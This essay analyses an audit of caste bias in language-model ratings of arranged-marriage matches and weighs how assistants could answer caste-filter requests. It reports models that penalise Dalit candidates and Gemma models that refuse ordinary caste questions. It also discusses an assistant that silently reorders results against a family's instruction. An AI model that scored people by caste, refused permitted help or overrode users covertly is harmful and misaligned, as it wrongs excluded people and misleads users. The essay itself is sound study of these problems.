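Only the gaps between these scores mean much, because the scores are not average ratings (some of the equivalent figures for Google's Gemini exceed 10, the top of the scale). A Dalit woman scores 3.31 points below a Brahmin woman when the evaluator is a Brahmin man, and the gap between Dalit and Brahmin men is 4.07 points when the evaluator is a Brahmin woman.

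Dalit evaluators also rate their own caste higher. From a Dalit woman's viewpoint, a Dalit man scores 8.23 and a Brahmin man 4.19. A Dalit user who asked GPT-5-nano about a Brahmin suitor might therefore be discouraged about as much as a Brahmin user who asked about a Dalit suitor.

Income mattered far less than caste. Averaged across the three ratings, a man in the lowest income range scored 0.63 points lower than one in the highest, and a man without a bachelor's degree scored 0.19 points lower than one with a degree. As a match for a Brahmin woman, a Brahmin man with the lowest income and no degree would score 6.80, compared with 4.57 for a Dalit graduate with the highest income.

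Naik and colleagues write that a higher income slightly reduces the caste penalty, but their estimates for women rating men seem to show a slight increase. Each step down or up the caste order lowers a man's social acceptance score by 1.15 points in the highest income range and 0.98 points in the lowest.

Some real families care much more about income. The Free Press Journal's *'80 LPA Or Higher Caste'* reports a matchmaker's account of a 32-year-old client who wanted only upper-caste men, unless they earned ₹80 lakh a year or more. The audit's top income range stopped at ₹75 lakh, so it would have missed an exception like hers. She is only one client, but the experiment with invented grooms in newspaper advertisements also found that discrimination weakened as income rose. The models may therefore overstate how rigid families are about caste.

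### Same-caste premium, distance and status

The researchers numbered the castes from 1 (Dalit) to 5 (Brahmin) and counted the steps between evaluator and candidate. When GPT-5-nano answered as a man, each step lowered a woman's rating by 1.04 points for social acceptance and 0.52 points for marital stability.

The figure of 1.04 is an average over a very uneven fall. In the table, a Brahmin man's score drops by 2.68 points between a Brahmin and a Kshatriya woman, and by only 0.63 over the next three steps. A second analysis describes this better by splitting the effect of caste into three parts:

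- A *same-caste premium*, which a candidate gets for belonging to the evaluator's caste.
- A *distance* effect, which lowers the rating further with each step between the two castes.
- A *status* effect, which raises or lowers a caste's ratings whoever the evaluator is.

For GPT-5-nano's male evaluators, the premium for social acceptance is 2.40 points and each step lowers the rating by 0.27. A Dalit woman is four steps from a Brahmin man, so the predicted gap is 2.40 + 4 × 0.27 = 3.48 points, close to the 3.31 in the table. Multiplying 1.04 by four gives 4.16, which overestimates the gap.

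The premium and distance together account for 92% of the caste-related variation in GPT-5-nano's social acceptance ratings. The models' ratings seem to reflect caste rank as well as a preference for similar people. Of the 60 possible orders of the five castes, counting an order and its reverse as one, the traditional order fitted the ratings best or second best in 25 of 30 tests across the five models. The models also tended to rate candidates from castes above the evaluator's higher than candidates from castes equally far below, by 0.43 points on average.

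Dalit candidates scored below the overall average in 26 of the 30 tests, while Brahmin candidates scored above it in only nine. Low status therefore lowers scores mainly for Dalits, much as Waghmore's "purity line" separates them from everyone else in matrimonial advertisements.

Part of the Dalit shortfall comes from distance in the caste order. A caste at either end is on average 2 steps from the five evaluators, compared with 1.6 steps for all candidates. At 0.27 points per step, the extra 0.4 steps would lower a Dalit woman's rating by about 0.11 points, enough to account for her entire 0.10-point shortfall with GPT-5-nano. But distance explains only a small part of the shortfall for Dalit men with the same model, who fall 0.37 points below average, and for Dalit women with Meta's Llama-4, who fall 1.14 points below.

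GPT-5-nano and Gemini also rate a marriage higher when the man has the higher caste. Classical Hindu rules preferred this arrangement, called *anuloma*, to the reverse. GPT-5-nano's scores for a Brahmin man and a Dalit woman are 6.45 from his viewpoint and 4.19 from hers, an average of 5.32. For a Dalit man and a Brahmin woman, the average is 4.94. Over all pairs of castes, marriages in which the man has the higher caste score higher on social acceptance, by 0.18 points in GPT-5-nano and 0.64 in Gemini. Both models therefore give their lowest ratings to marriages between a high-caste woman and a Dalit man.

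### Differences between the models

The next table compares the five models on social acceptance when a woman rates men, as in the Pune case. The last column averages both partners' viewpoints.

| Model | Same-caste premium | Change per step of distance | Dalit men compared with average | Advantage if the man's caste is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 2.83 | −0.28 | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.60 | −0.95 | −0.98 | 0.64 |
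| Llama-4 | 1.19 | −0.54 | −1.16 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| BharatGPT-3B-Indic | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.01 |

Gemini is the most sensitive to caste distance. Qwen, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, doesn't rate matches higher for a shared caste, but it rates Dalits lower whoever the evaluator is. In every model, Brahmin, Kshatriya and Vaishya evaluators gave Dalit candidates the lowest average scores across the three ratings.

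BharatGPT, an Indian model tuned for Indian languages, shows a different pattern. Its ratings depend mostly on the evaluator's caste, and when it answers as a Dalit it rates everyone about a point lower. Naik and colleagues conclude that local training didn't remove caste from its ratings. They are right, but the ratings may not mean much. When BharatGPT answered as a woman, it rated men in the lowest income range 0.74 points higher for social acceptance than men in the highest, which doesn't match how Indian families would judge them. BharatGPT and Qwen are both very small by current standards, and the researchers suggest that such small models may be unable to relate two people's castes to each other.

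The audit is therefore most informative about GPT-5-nano, Gemini and Llama-4. All three rate same-caste matches higher than cross-caste ones, give lower ratings as the distance between castes grows, and rate social acceptance lower for Dalits.

### Telling the model to ignore caste

A company that builds a matchmaking service on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can add an instruction. To test this approach, the researchers repeated the audit after instructing the model to be a "fairness-aware rater", avoid stereotypes about caste, gender, religion and community, ignore caste labels, and not adopt biased viewpoints.

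With Llama-4, the gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings fell by about a third, from 1.61 to 1.08 points for male evaluators and from 1.41 to 0.93 for female evaluators. With BharatGPT, it fell from 0.53 to 0.16 for female evaluators but barely changed for male evaluators, from 0.38 to 0.39. The researchers ran this test only on these two models, so the effect on GPT-5-nano and Gemini, which had larger gaps, is unknown.

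Llama-4 improved mostly because it gave same-caste matches a smaller bonus, but its ratings still fell with caste distance. Naik and colleagues suspect that later training and instructions suppress an open preference for one's own caste but leave a graded ranking of castes that the model learned from its original training text. Singha (2026), in *AI has learned caste — and caste bias*, similarly describes models that avoid openly casteist language but keep the underlying associations.

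A simpler explanation for at least some of the remaining gap is that the prompt's instructions conflicted. The fairness rule told the model to ignore caste, but the rest of the prompt still told it to answer as, say, a Brahmin groom and to judge whether his family would accept the match. It could hardly judge that accurately without considering caste, so the result may show only how Llama-4 handled the conflict.

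### Prediction or endorsement

"Would the family accept this match?" is a question about other people's attitudes. In Pew's survey, nearly two-thirds of Indians said it was very important to stop marriages across caste. A model that gave a Brahmin–Dalit couple the same acceptance score as a Brahmin–Brahmin couple would be wrong about many families. According to the researchers, the prompt also presented the evaluator as coming from a traditional family, which makes a low score even more likely to be accurate. A low rating may therefore be a correct prediction of prejudice, without implying that the model approves of it.

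Some of the results fit this reading well. With GPT-5-nano, caste distance lowers ratings of marital stability, which concerns the couple, about half as much as ratings of social acceptance, which concerns their relatives. A low income lowers stability ratings more than twice as much as acceptance ratings. A sensible forecaster might well expect relatives to care about caste and money troubles to strain a marriage. The models' preference for same-caste matches also resembles that of Shaadi.com's users.

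The researchers reply that role-play may not fully explain the results, because differences by caste persisted after they told the models to ignore caste labels and refuse biased viewpoints. They concede that this doesn't settle the matter, since the prompt still assigned the model a caste. They also warn against reading the ratings as the real beliefs of people from these castes.

The ratings can be defended as predictions only if they are accurate, and the audit had no real marriages to compare them with. From a Brahmin woman's viewpoint, GPT-5-nano scores marriage to a Dalit man 2.15 points lower for stability than marriage to a Brahmin man. The research on mixed marriages that Naik and colleagues cite finds that the risk of a break-up varies from group to group, which gives little support for a penalty at every step of caste distance.

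Two changes to the prompt would help show whether the model is predicting people's objections to a match or endorsing them. The researchers propose comparing prompts that state the evaluator's caste with prompts that omit it. Another prompt could describe a family that has written "caste no bar" and means it. If the model still rated the Dalit man lower for that family, it could not be predicting the family's objections, at least if the question did not mention the neighbours.

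Even an accurate prediction can act as an endorsement when it is shown as a score. If an app tells the woman in Pune that her "compatibility" with a Dalit engineer is 4 out of 10, she will probably take this as a judgement about the two of them. If the score is low because the model predicts that some uncles would object, she needs to know that, since she may not care what they think or may know that her own uncles wouldn't mind. A prediction for the average family would also mislead the sizeable minority who have no caste preference.

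### What the audit leaves out

The audit's five caste labels are the four varnas plus Dalit, but families usually choose by jati. The audit counts two Brahmins from different jatis as a same-caste match, though the parents in Pune might reject that match. The results therefore can't show how a model would treat the file's 15 men from other communities, some of whom may share the family's varna. The audit also covers only stated castes, not inferred ones.

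Naik and colleagues used one prompt, asked only for numbers and did not test any deployed site or app. An assistant that answers in sentences might compare two men by their jobs and cities without mentioning caste, or explain at length why families prefer their own caste. The companies behind the AI matchmakers that Hindustan Times described may have given their models extra instructions.

The researchers collected the ratings between October 2025 and January 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer models. Dasanaike has tested more recent ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but those tests had the models classify people and records, not rate couples.

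Other tests suggest that caste bias varies widely between models. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models tested, had the highest caste bias score when the passage only hinted at caste, so larger models aren't necessarily less biased. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, still had a bias score of 0.41 when the passage named the caste outright. *IndiCASA* (2025) compared small open models and found almost twice as much caste bias in Phi-3.5-mini (32.5) as in Gemma-3 1B (17.1).

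*IndiCASA* also reports that Google's Gemma models often refused to respond to prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A model that refuses can't rate a Dalit man lower because of his caste, but it also can't help a Dalit woman who wants to know how a family is likely to treat her. A bias test that counted only stereotyped answers would miss this problem.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open framework for testing models on Indian languages and culture, could make new models easier to check. Its caste questions use the same five groups as the matchmaking audit, so the results would not show differences between jatis either. It also tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people, which is a different task from comparing two suitors.

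### Compatibility scores without a caste filter

Users can see and change a caste filter, even on the apps that The Indian Express' *Love, with a caste filter* criticises for listing caste beside hobbies. A compatibility score can combine caste with income, schooling and diet, and a user who left every caste setting on "any" could not tell that caste was included. If an app sorts profiles by that score, Dalit men move down the list for everyone, including users who would gladly have met them. Singha argues that AI systems have their most serious effects in this kind of ranking and screening, more than in conversation.

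Even people who would apply any filter a user wants can object to a caste penalty hidden in a match score, because the user didn't choose it.

Naik and colleagues recommend that companies check whether a candidate's score changes when only his caste is changed, and that they avoid single compatibility scores. They also say that AI systems shouldn't let caste be a basis for "exclusionary filtering". Their audit supports this last recommendation less, because it measured what models add to a judgement, not what happens when a user asks for a filter.

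Users may find advice unrealistic if it takes no account of caste. A woman whose parents would cut her off for marrying a Dalit needs to think about that before she meets a Dalit match. But the assistant doesn't have to include her parents' likely reaction in his score. If she asks how her relatives might react, it can answer that separately.

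## Design options between refusal and compliance

An assistant given 40 biodatas and the instruction "our community only" can do more than comply or refuse. It can keep profiles that leave the community field blank, ask how firm the rule is, reorder the list or decline part of the task. AI developers publish rules for their models that are relevant to some of these options, though the developers don't seem to have had matchmaking in mind.

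### What developers' published rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, and neither operators nor users can override them. An operator's instructions outrank a user's. Defaults come last, and the assistant may drop them when the context suggests it. OpenAI prefers to make as many of its rules as possible defaults, to avoid being paternalistic.

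Under a root rule on fairness, an assistant helping with a decision "shouldn't discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless law or context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras's theorem must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The assistant would assign a "family fit" score just as it assigns that mark, so the rule clearly forbids lowering the score because a man is Dalit, provided caste counts as a protected trait. It is less clear whether the rule covers a criterion the user supplies.

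OpenAI's root rule against hateful content includes an example that resembles "no SC". A user asks for an advertisement for a fun, active roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people." OpenAI wants the assistant to write the advertisement, leave out the racial exclusion and explain that it would be discriminatory. If the user writes "No parents" instead, the assistant should include that exclusion. American housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, so OpenAI isn't simply following the law.

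By analogy, an assistant would draft the Pune family's matrimonial advertisement without "SC/ST please excuse". The analogy is weaker for a private shortlist, which isn't published. The example also doesn't cover a user who asks for a white roommate, so it gives little guidance on "our community only". For this rule, OpenAI lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as protected, followed by "etc.", which could include caste.

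Under another rule, the assistant should classify or reformat text the user has pasted in, even if it is sensitive. For instance, it may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. Sorting biodatas by the caste they state is a similar task. But this permission relaxes only the restrictions on sensitive content, so the fairness rule still applies. The permission also covers only what is in the user's text, so it doesn't extend to guessing a caste that a biodata doesn't state.

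OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, apply to the people and businesses that use its models. They don't mention caste or choosing a partner, but they forbid classifying individuals by "personal traits", which includes "inferring sensitive attributes". This ban applies much more naturally to guessing a caste that a man left out than to filtering by one he stated. Read literally, it would cover both, but it would also stop a matrimonial site from sorting men by height, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant.

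OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* twice since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the fairness rule in either revision.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 warns against moralising when nobody has asked for ethical advice. It also tells Claude not to help an operator discriminate illegally against users because of a protected characteristic, but the men in the Pune file aren't users of the assistant, so that protection doesn't obviously cover them. Google's hate-speech policy for YouTube lists caste as a protected characteristic, but it covers what people post, not how an assistant helps someone look for a husband.

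Published rules also do not reliably predict how a model will respond to a user. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *SpecEval* (2025) treats how well models follow such documents as a question that still needs measurement.

### Eight replies to "our community only"

The table lists the options from least to most intervention. Of the 40 men, nine state the family's community, 19 state another and 12 state none.

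| Option | Sample reply | What the user gets | Whom it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the filter silently | "Here are nine matches." | 9 profiles | Those who would simply help, in part |
| Apply it to declared caste only | "Nine state your community. Twelve state none, so I've listed them separately." | 9 profiles, with 12 set aside | Those who would help, with or without limits |
| Ask whether it is a must | "Which of your criteria are musts, and which are preferences?" | 9 profiles and the 12, or all 40 | Those who would help within limits |
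| Rank instead of removing | "Your community comes first, and everyone else follows." | All 40, reordered | Some who would refuse, and others if the user agrees |
| Report the cost | "The community filter removes 19 men, and the city filter removes 11." | The filtered list, with counts | Those who would help within limits |
| Mention an alternative once | "If nine is too few, I can also search by language and diet." | 9 profiles, the 12 and an offer | Those who would help within limits, if the offer isn't a nudge |
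| Decline one part | "I won't guess caste from surnames, but I can draft a question to the 12 families." | 9 profiles, with 12 unresolved | Those who would help within limits |
| Refuse to sort by caste | "I don't sort by caste, but I can compare all 40 on work, city and diet." | All 40, in no caste order | Those who would refuse |

### Applying the filter

The silent filter is quick and doesn't lecture the user, but it drops the 12 blank profiles without telling her. If those men resemble the 28 who stated a caste, about four of them belong to her community, and her list of nine would be missing almost a third of the men she wanted. She also can't tell if the assistant has misread a profile.

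Filtering by declared caste handles profiles that leave caste blank without guessing, though the family has some extra reading to do. Deciding what counts as a declaration is difficult because people describe their castes in many different ways. The assistant has to decide whether two spellings, or a jati and its sub-group, are the same. If a man's profile says only "Brahmin", the family can't tell whether he belongs to their own Brahmin jati. The assistant should list him with the unknowns, since calling him a match or a mismatch would be a guess.

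Separate treatment can also make the 12 men look as if they have something to hide. The assistant can reduce this by handling every missing field the same way, so that "community not stated" appears beside "income not stated".

### Asking and ranking

When parents ask for matches "only" from their caste, the assistant already knows that caste is a requirement. Asking whether it is one makes more sense when a family writes something vaguer, such as "we're looking in our community", and the question is fairer if it also covers city, income and diet. It adds one exchange to the conversation, and it can fail because a parent may answer for a daughter who would have answered differently.

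OpenAI says that when a user's intent is unclear, the assistant shouldn't ask about it just to decide whether to refuse. Asking which criteria are essential fits that guidance, because the answer changes which matches are listed, not whether the assistant helps. Asking "Why do you want only your own community?" is harder to defend, and it would also make a Dalit woman who fears certain families justify herself.

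Ranking keeps every man in the results, but his chance of being noticed depends on the weight given to caste. Suppose the assistant scores men for a woman, giving each up to 10 points for work, city, age and diet, plus a bonus if he is from her community. With a bonus of 3, a man from another community who scores 9 ranks above a man from hers who scores 5 and totals 8. With a bonus above 10, every man from her community ranks above every man from outside it. On a site with ten thousand profiles, three hundred of them from her jati, that bonus would put all three hundred first, and few users would scroll past them.

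The user should choose how much weight her caste preference carries, or at least know what the weight is. The assistant must also rank matches from outside her preferred castes by her other criteria. If it placed castes it rated as "closer" above Dalits, it would be adding a caste ranking that she hadn't asked for.

When a family asks to see only men of certain castes, ranking the profiles instead of filtering them is a poor response unless the assistant says what it is doing. If it returns all 40 men as though it had followed the instruction, it has overruled the family and hidden this from them. People who favour refusal might welcome the result because the Dalit men stay visible, but the family will notice by the tenth profile and will have good reason to trust the assistant less.

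### Reporting the cost and offering an alternative

Counts can show a family how its rule affects the search. The most useful figure is the number of removed men who meet every other criterion. If six of the 19 do, the parents may reconsider. If none do, staying within their community has not ruled out anyone who was otherwise suitable, and the assistant should be just as ready to tell them so.

The assistant should say how many profiles each hard filter removed, so that the count doesn't become a nudge, though this makes the reply longer. It also shouldn't single out an attractive man whose profile was removed and describe him.

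An offer to search by other criteria is most useful when the list of matches is short. Nine matches may be plenty, but a family left with one could benefit from an offer to look for vegetarian Marathi speakers from any community. If the offer depends on the length of the list and not on which filter shortened it, a user whose strict height requirement leaves few matches will get one too. The assistant should make the offer once and drop the subject if the user ignores it. Even one offer could cause trouble for a daughter whose father reads her phone, so the assistant should not make it if she has shown any sign of fear.

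### Declining one part of the request

OpenAI's roommate example follows this pattern, since the assistant omits the offending line and does the rest. If a family asks for "no SC", the assistant might reply, "I won't remove people for being SC, but I can compare all 40 on work, city and diet." The family then sees everyone, including the four Dalit men.

The family can get round this by listing the castes it accepts instead. A company that chooses this option also relies partly on the case for refusal, and it should say so rather than describe the policy as neutral.

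Declining requests to infer caste has broader support. The guesses are often wrong, and the men never agreed to them. The assistant can instead draft a message asking the 12 families. This takes longer, and some may find the question unwelcome, but each man can decide whether to answer. A user might instead ask what each surname "usually indicates", one at a time. The assistant can explain in general terms why surnames mislead, but answering that question for each of the 12 named men would sort them by caste anyway.

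OpenAI says that a user who asks whether she should leave her boyfriend should hear that only she can decide. If she asked an assistant to judge which of two men would make the better husband, it could likewise decline to choose, but that alone would be of little use. It can also point out that one man works in Pune and the other wants to move abroad, and ask which matters more to her.

### Refusing to sort by caste

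A complete refusal is the easiest policy to state and test. It gives every community the same answer and avoids arguments about wording, but it turns away Dalits and Parsis who want to marry within their own groups.

OpenAI's documents give this option limited support. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it meant the Spec to cover all the reasons for which its models should refuse a request, so a refusal of "our community only" would probably have to rely on the fairness rule, which doesn't clearly apply to a user's own criteria for a spouse. Supporters could also cite OpenAI's promise not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion", since an assistant that filters for millions of families excludes people on a large scale. But OpenAI makes that promise alongside commitments about manipulation and civic life, so it may have had political exclusion in mind.

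A badly designed refusal can block any message that mentions caste. A woman may ask what a gotra is, or how to respond when a suitor's mother asks about her jati. She isn't asking the assistant to filter anyone, so a company that refuses filter requests should check that its model still answers questions like these.

When a family asks for "our community only", filtering by declared caste and setting aside profiles that leave it blank seems the best of these options. The assistant does what the family asked, tells them what it couldn't determine and adds no opinion about caste. The strongest objection is still that this removes the four Dalit men from the list, which only ranking or refusal would avoid.

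### What a matrimonial site decides

An operator makes many of these choices before anyone uses the service, including whether users must state a caste. If the field is compulsory, users who would rather not say must disclose their caste, lie or leave. Making it optional helps them only if the filters keep profiles that leave it blank. Otherwise, they are excluded from every search that uses the field.

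Other users' assumptions can also pressure a man to state his caste. If families suspect that men who leave the field blank come from low-ranked castes, men from high-ranked castes have a reason to fill it in. As they do, the suspicion becomes more accurate, and men from middle-ranking castes have a reason to follow. Eventually, a blank field may reveal what the remaining men hoped to keep private. A site could prevent this by hiding everyone's caste until two people have shown interest in each other. It would also have to switch off the caste filter, because users could otherwise work out a man's caste by checking which searches include him.

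Purohit and colleagues fault matrimonial sites for providing no safeguards against discrimination by users. A default of "open to all" is the mildest safeguard because anyone with a firm preference can still change it. It also reduces the risk of a legal claim that the site itself excluded Dalits.

*Reciprocal visibility*, which hides a woman's profile from members of any group she filters out, is harder to judge. Suppose 600 of a site's 1,000 women filter out Dalit men. Without reciprocal visibility, a Dalit man sees all 1,000 women and may send most of his messages to people who will never see his profile. With it, he sees only the other 400 and wastes less effort. But he also can't contact any of the 600, some of whom his message might have persuaded, and he can't tell how many women have excluded him. A site could publish the share of searches that exclude each group, which would make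 the overall exclusion public without showing him individual rejections.

Regional settings let an operator adapt to local law, for example by offering a caste filter in India but not in Britain. But when a family in Leicester looks for a groom in Pune, the site has to decide which country's rules apply. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits not to let localisation override anything above its lowest level of rules, except to comply with the law. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. Under that commitment, ChatGPT shouldn't rank Dalit men lower in India on the grounds that local custom permits it.

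A matrimonial site's instructions to its assistant also affect what a user can get. If the site tells the assistant never to filter by caste, the woman doesn't get her filter there, because an operator's instructions outrank a user's. She might still get it from a general assistant that has no such instruction. OpenAI says the assistant must not quietly apply an operator's rule in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked the rule as confidential. In its example, an operator allows only metric units, and when a user asks for miles, the assistant says it can't use them and then gives the distance in kilometres. A matrimonial assistant could likewise say that it can't filter by caste, then offer the comparisons it can make.

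If the site instead tells the assistant to favour each user's own caste when nobody has asked for this, the instruction conflicts with the root rule on fairness. If caste is a protected trait, the assistant should ignore the instruction. No published test seems to have checked whether current models would ignore it.

An operator that wants match scores to ignore caste shouldn't rely on an instruction alone, since telling one model to ignore caste narrowed the gap between its scores for same-caste and other matches but didn't close it. The operator can remove the caste field before the model reads a profile and apply any filter the user has chosen in ordinary code. Surnames and home towns would still give the model some clues about caste.

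Conversational matchmakers need rules on caste even if they have no caste field. Romeo & Juliet, a British service, uses one AI program to interview clients and another to choose their matches. Hindustan Times reported that it was about to launch in India. Clients list their "non-negotiables", such as political opinions or education, and some will name a caste. On Flutrr, an AI avatar of one client can chat with avatars of potential partners. If one avatar asked another for its client's caste, the answer could end a match before either person knew the question had been asked. An operator could bar avatars from disclosing a client's caste without that client's permission.

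### The skin-tone filter

In 2020 Shaadi.com removed a skin-tone filter that let users search for people who described themselves as "fair", "wheatish" or "dark". The Swaddle reports that the company did so in response to a petition by two users, Hetal Lakhani and Meghan Nagpal, although it had defended the filter as something parents required. Shaadi.com kept its filters for religion, caste, height and income.

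So a company may be able to remove a filter even if it claims that its customers need it. The effect of removing the skin-colour filter on darker-skinned users is unknown. Shaadi.com doesn't seem to have published how often they received messages or replies before and after the change. The petition predicted that people would go on judging suitability by skin colour, and aimed only to stop the site from "giving users the option to discriminate" in this way.

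Removing a caste filter could have a larger or smaller effect than removing a complexion filter. People who care about complexion can still judge it from photographs. They usually can't see caste in a photograph, so removing both the caste filter and the caste field from profiles would hide more. But families routinely ask about caste before agreeing to meet, which could make the effect smaller.

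### When a father writes "no SC"

Suppose the woman's father pastes in the 40 biodatas and asks the assistant to remove anyone who is SC. He can't justify this by appealing to liberty, since he isn't the one marrying, or to shared custom, since he would accept men from many other communities. The filter would also limit his daughter's choice, even if she may choose freely from the remaining list, because she would never see the men he removed.

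Declining the exclusion is easier to justify when a father asks for it than when his daughter does. The assistant could write: "I won't remove SC profiles, but I can compare all 40 on work, city and diet. Has your daughter said what matters to her?" It should ask this to learn her wishes, not to test him, because he can invent an answer. If he says that she wants the exclusion too, the case for respecting her liberty becomes stronger, but the assistant would still be removing four men because they are Dalit.

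The refusal may achieve very little, because the father can write "our community only" instead and the search will still exclude the four Dalit men. A company may still refuse instructions that single out Dalits, but it can't claim that this policy gives Dalit men a better chance in this family's search.

### When a woman in danger asks for a guess

The opposite case is a Dalit woman who says that men from a particular caste attacked her family. She wants to know which of the men in the 12 blank profiles belong to that caste. She has a better reason for asking than the mother who wants to find "ours", and a wrong answer could do her far more harm.

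A guess could mislead her, because a man without a telltale surname may still belong to the caste she fears. If the assistant told her he was "probably not" from that caste, she might relax a precaution she needed. Warning her about every man who might belong to it would be safer, but with so few clues the assistant might have to warn her about all 12.

The assistant also can't verify her account. A brother who wants to know the caste of the man his sister is seeing could tell the same story, and the assistant's guess might then endanger that man. OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes applies even when a user reports danger. The company may grant exceptions to approved partners, but that wouldn't help someone in an ordinary chat.

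An assistant can decline to guess and still help. OpenAI wants its models to try to prevent imminent harm without being judgemental or taking over. In its example, a user reports a stranger lingering outside her home, and the assistant should tell her to call the emergency services but not announce that it is calling the police for her. The assistant could help the woman with the 12 profiles in a similar way. After checking that she can talk privately and isn't in immediate danger, it can separate out the men who have stated a caste and draft a question for a trusted relative or friend to send to the others without revealing her name or address. It can also suggest that she treat every unanswered question as unresolved, and that she not share her address with a man or meet him alone until she knows more about the man's family.

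Another woman may be in danger from her own family. Her father has demanded a list of men from their community, and she is afraid to return with too few. The assistant can give her the nine men and list the other 12 under "community not stated", with a message to each family asking for the missing detail. She can then show her father an accurate list and explain why it is incomplete. If the assistant guessed and wrongly listed a man as a member of the community, she might have to explain the mistake.
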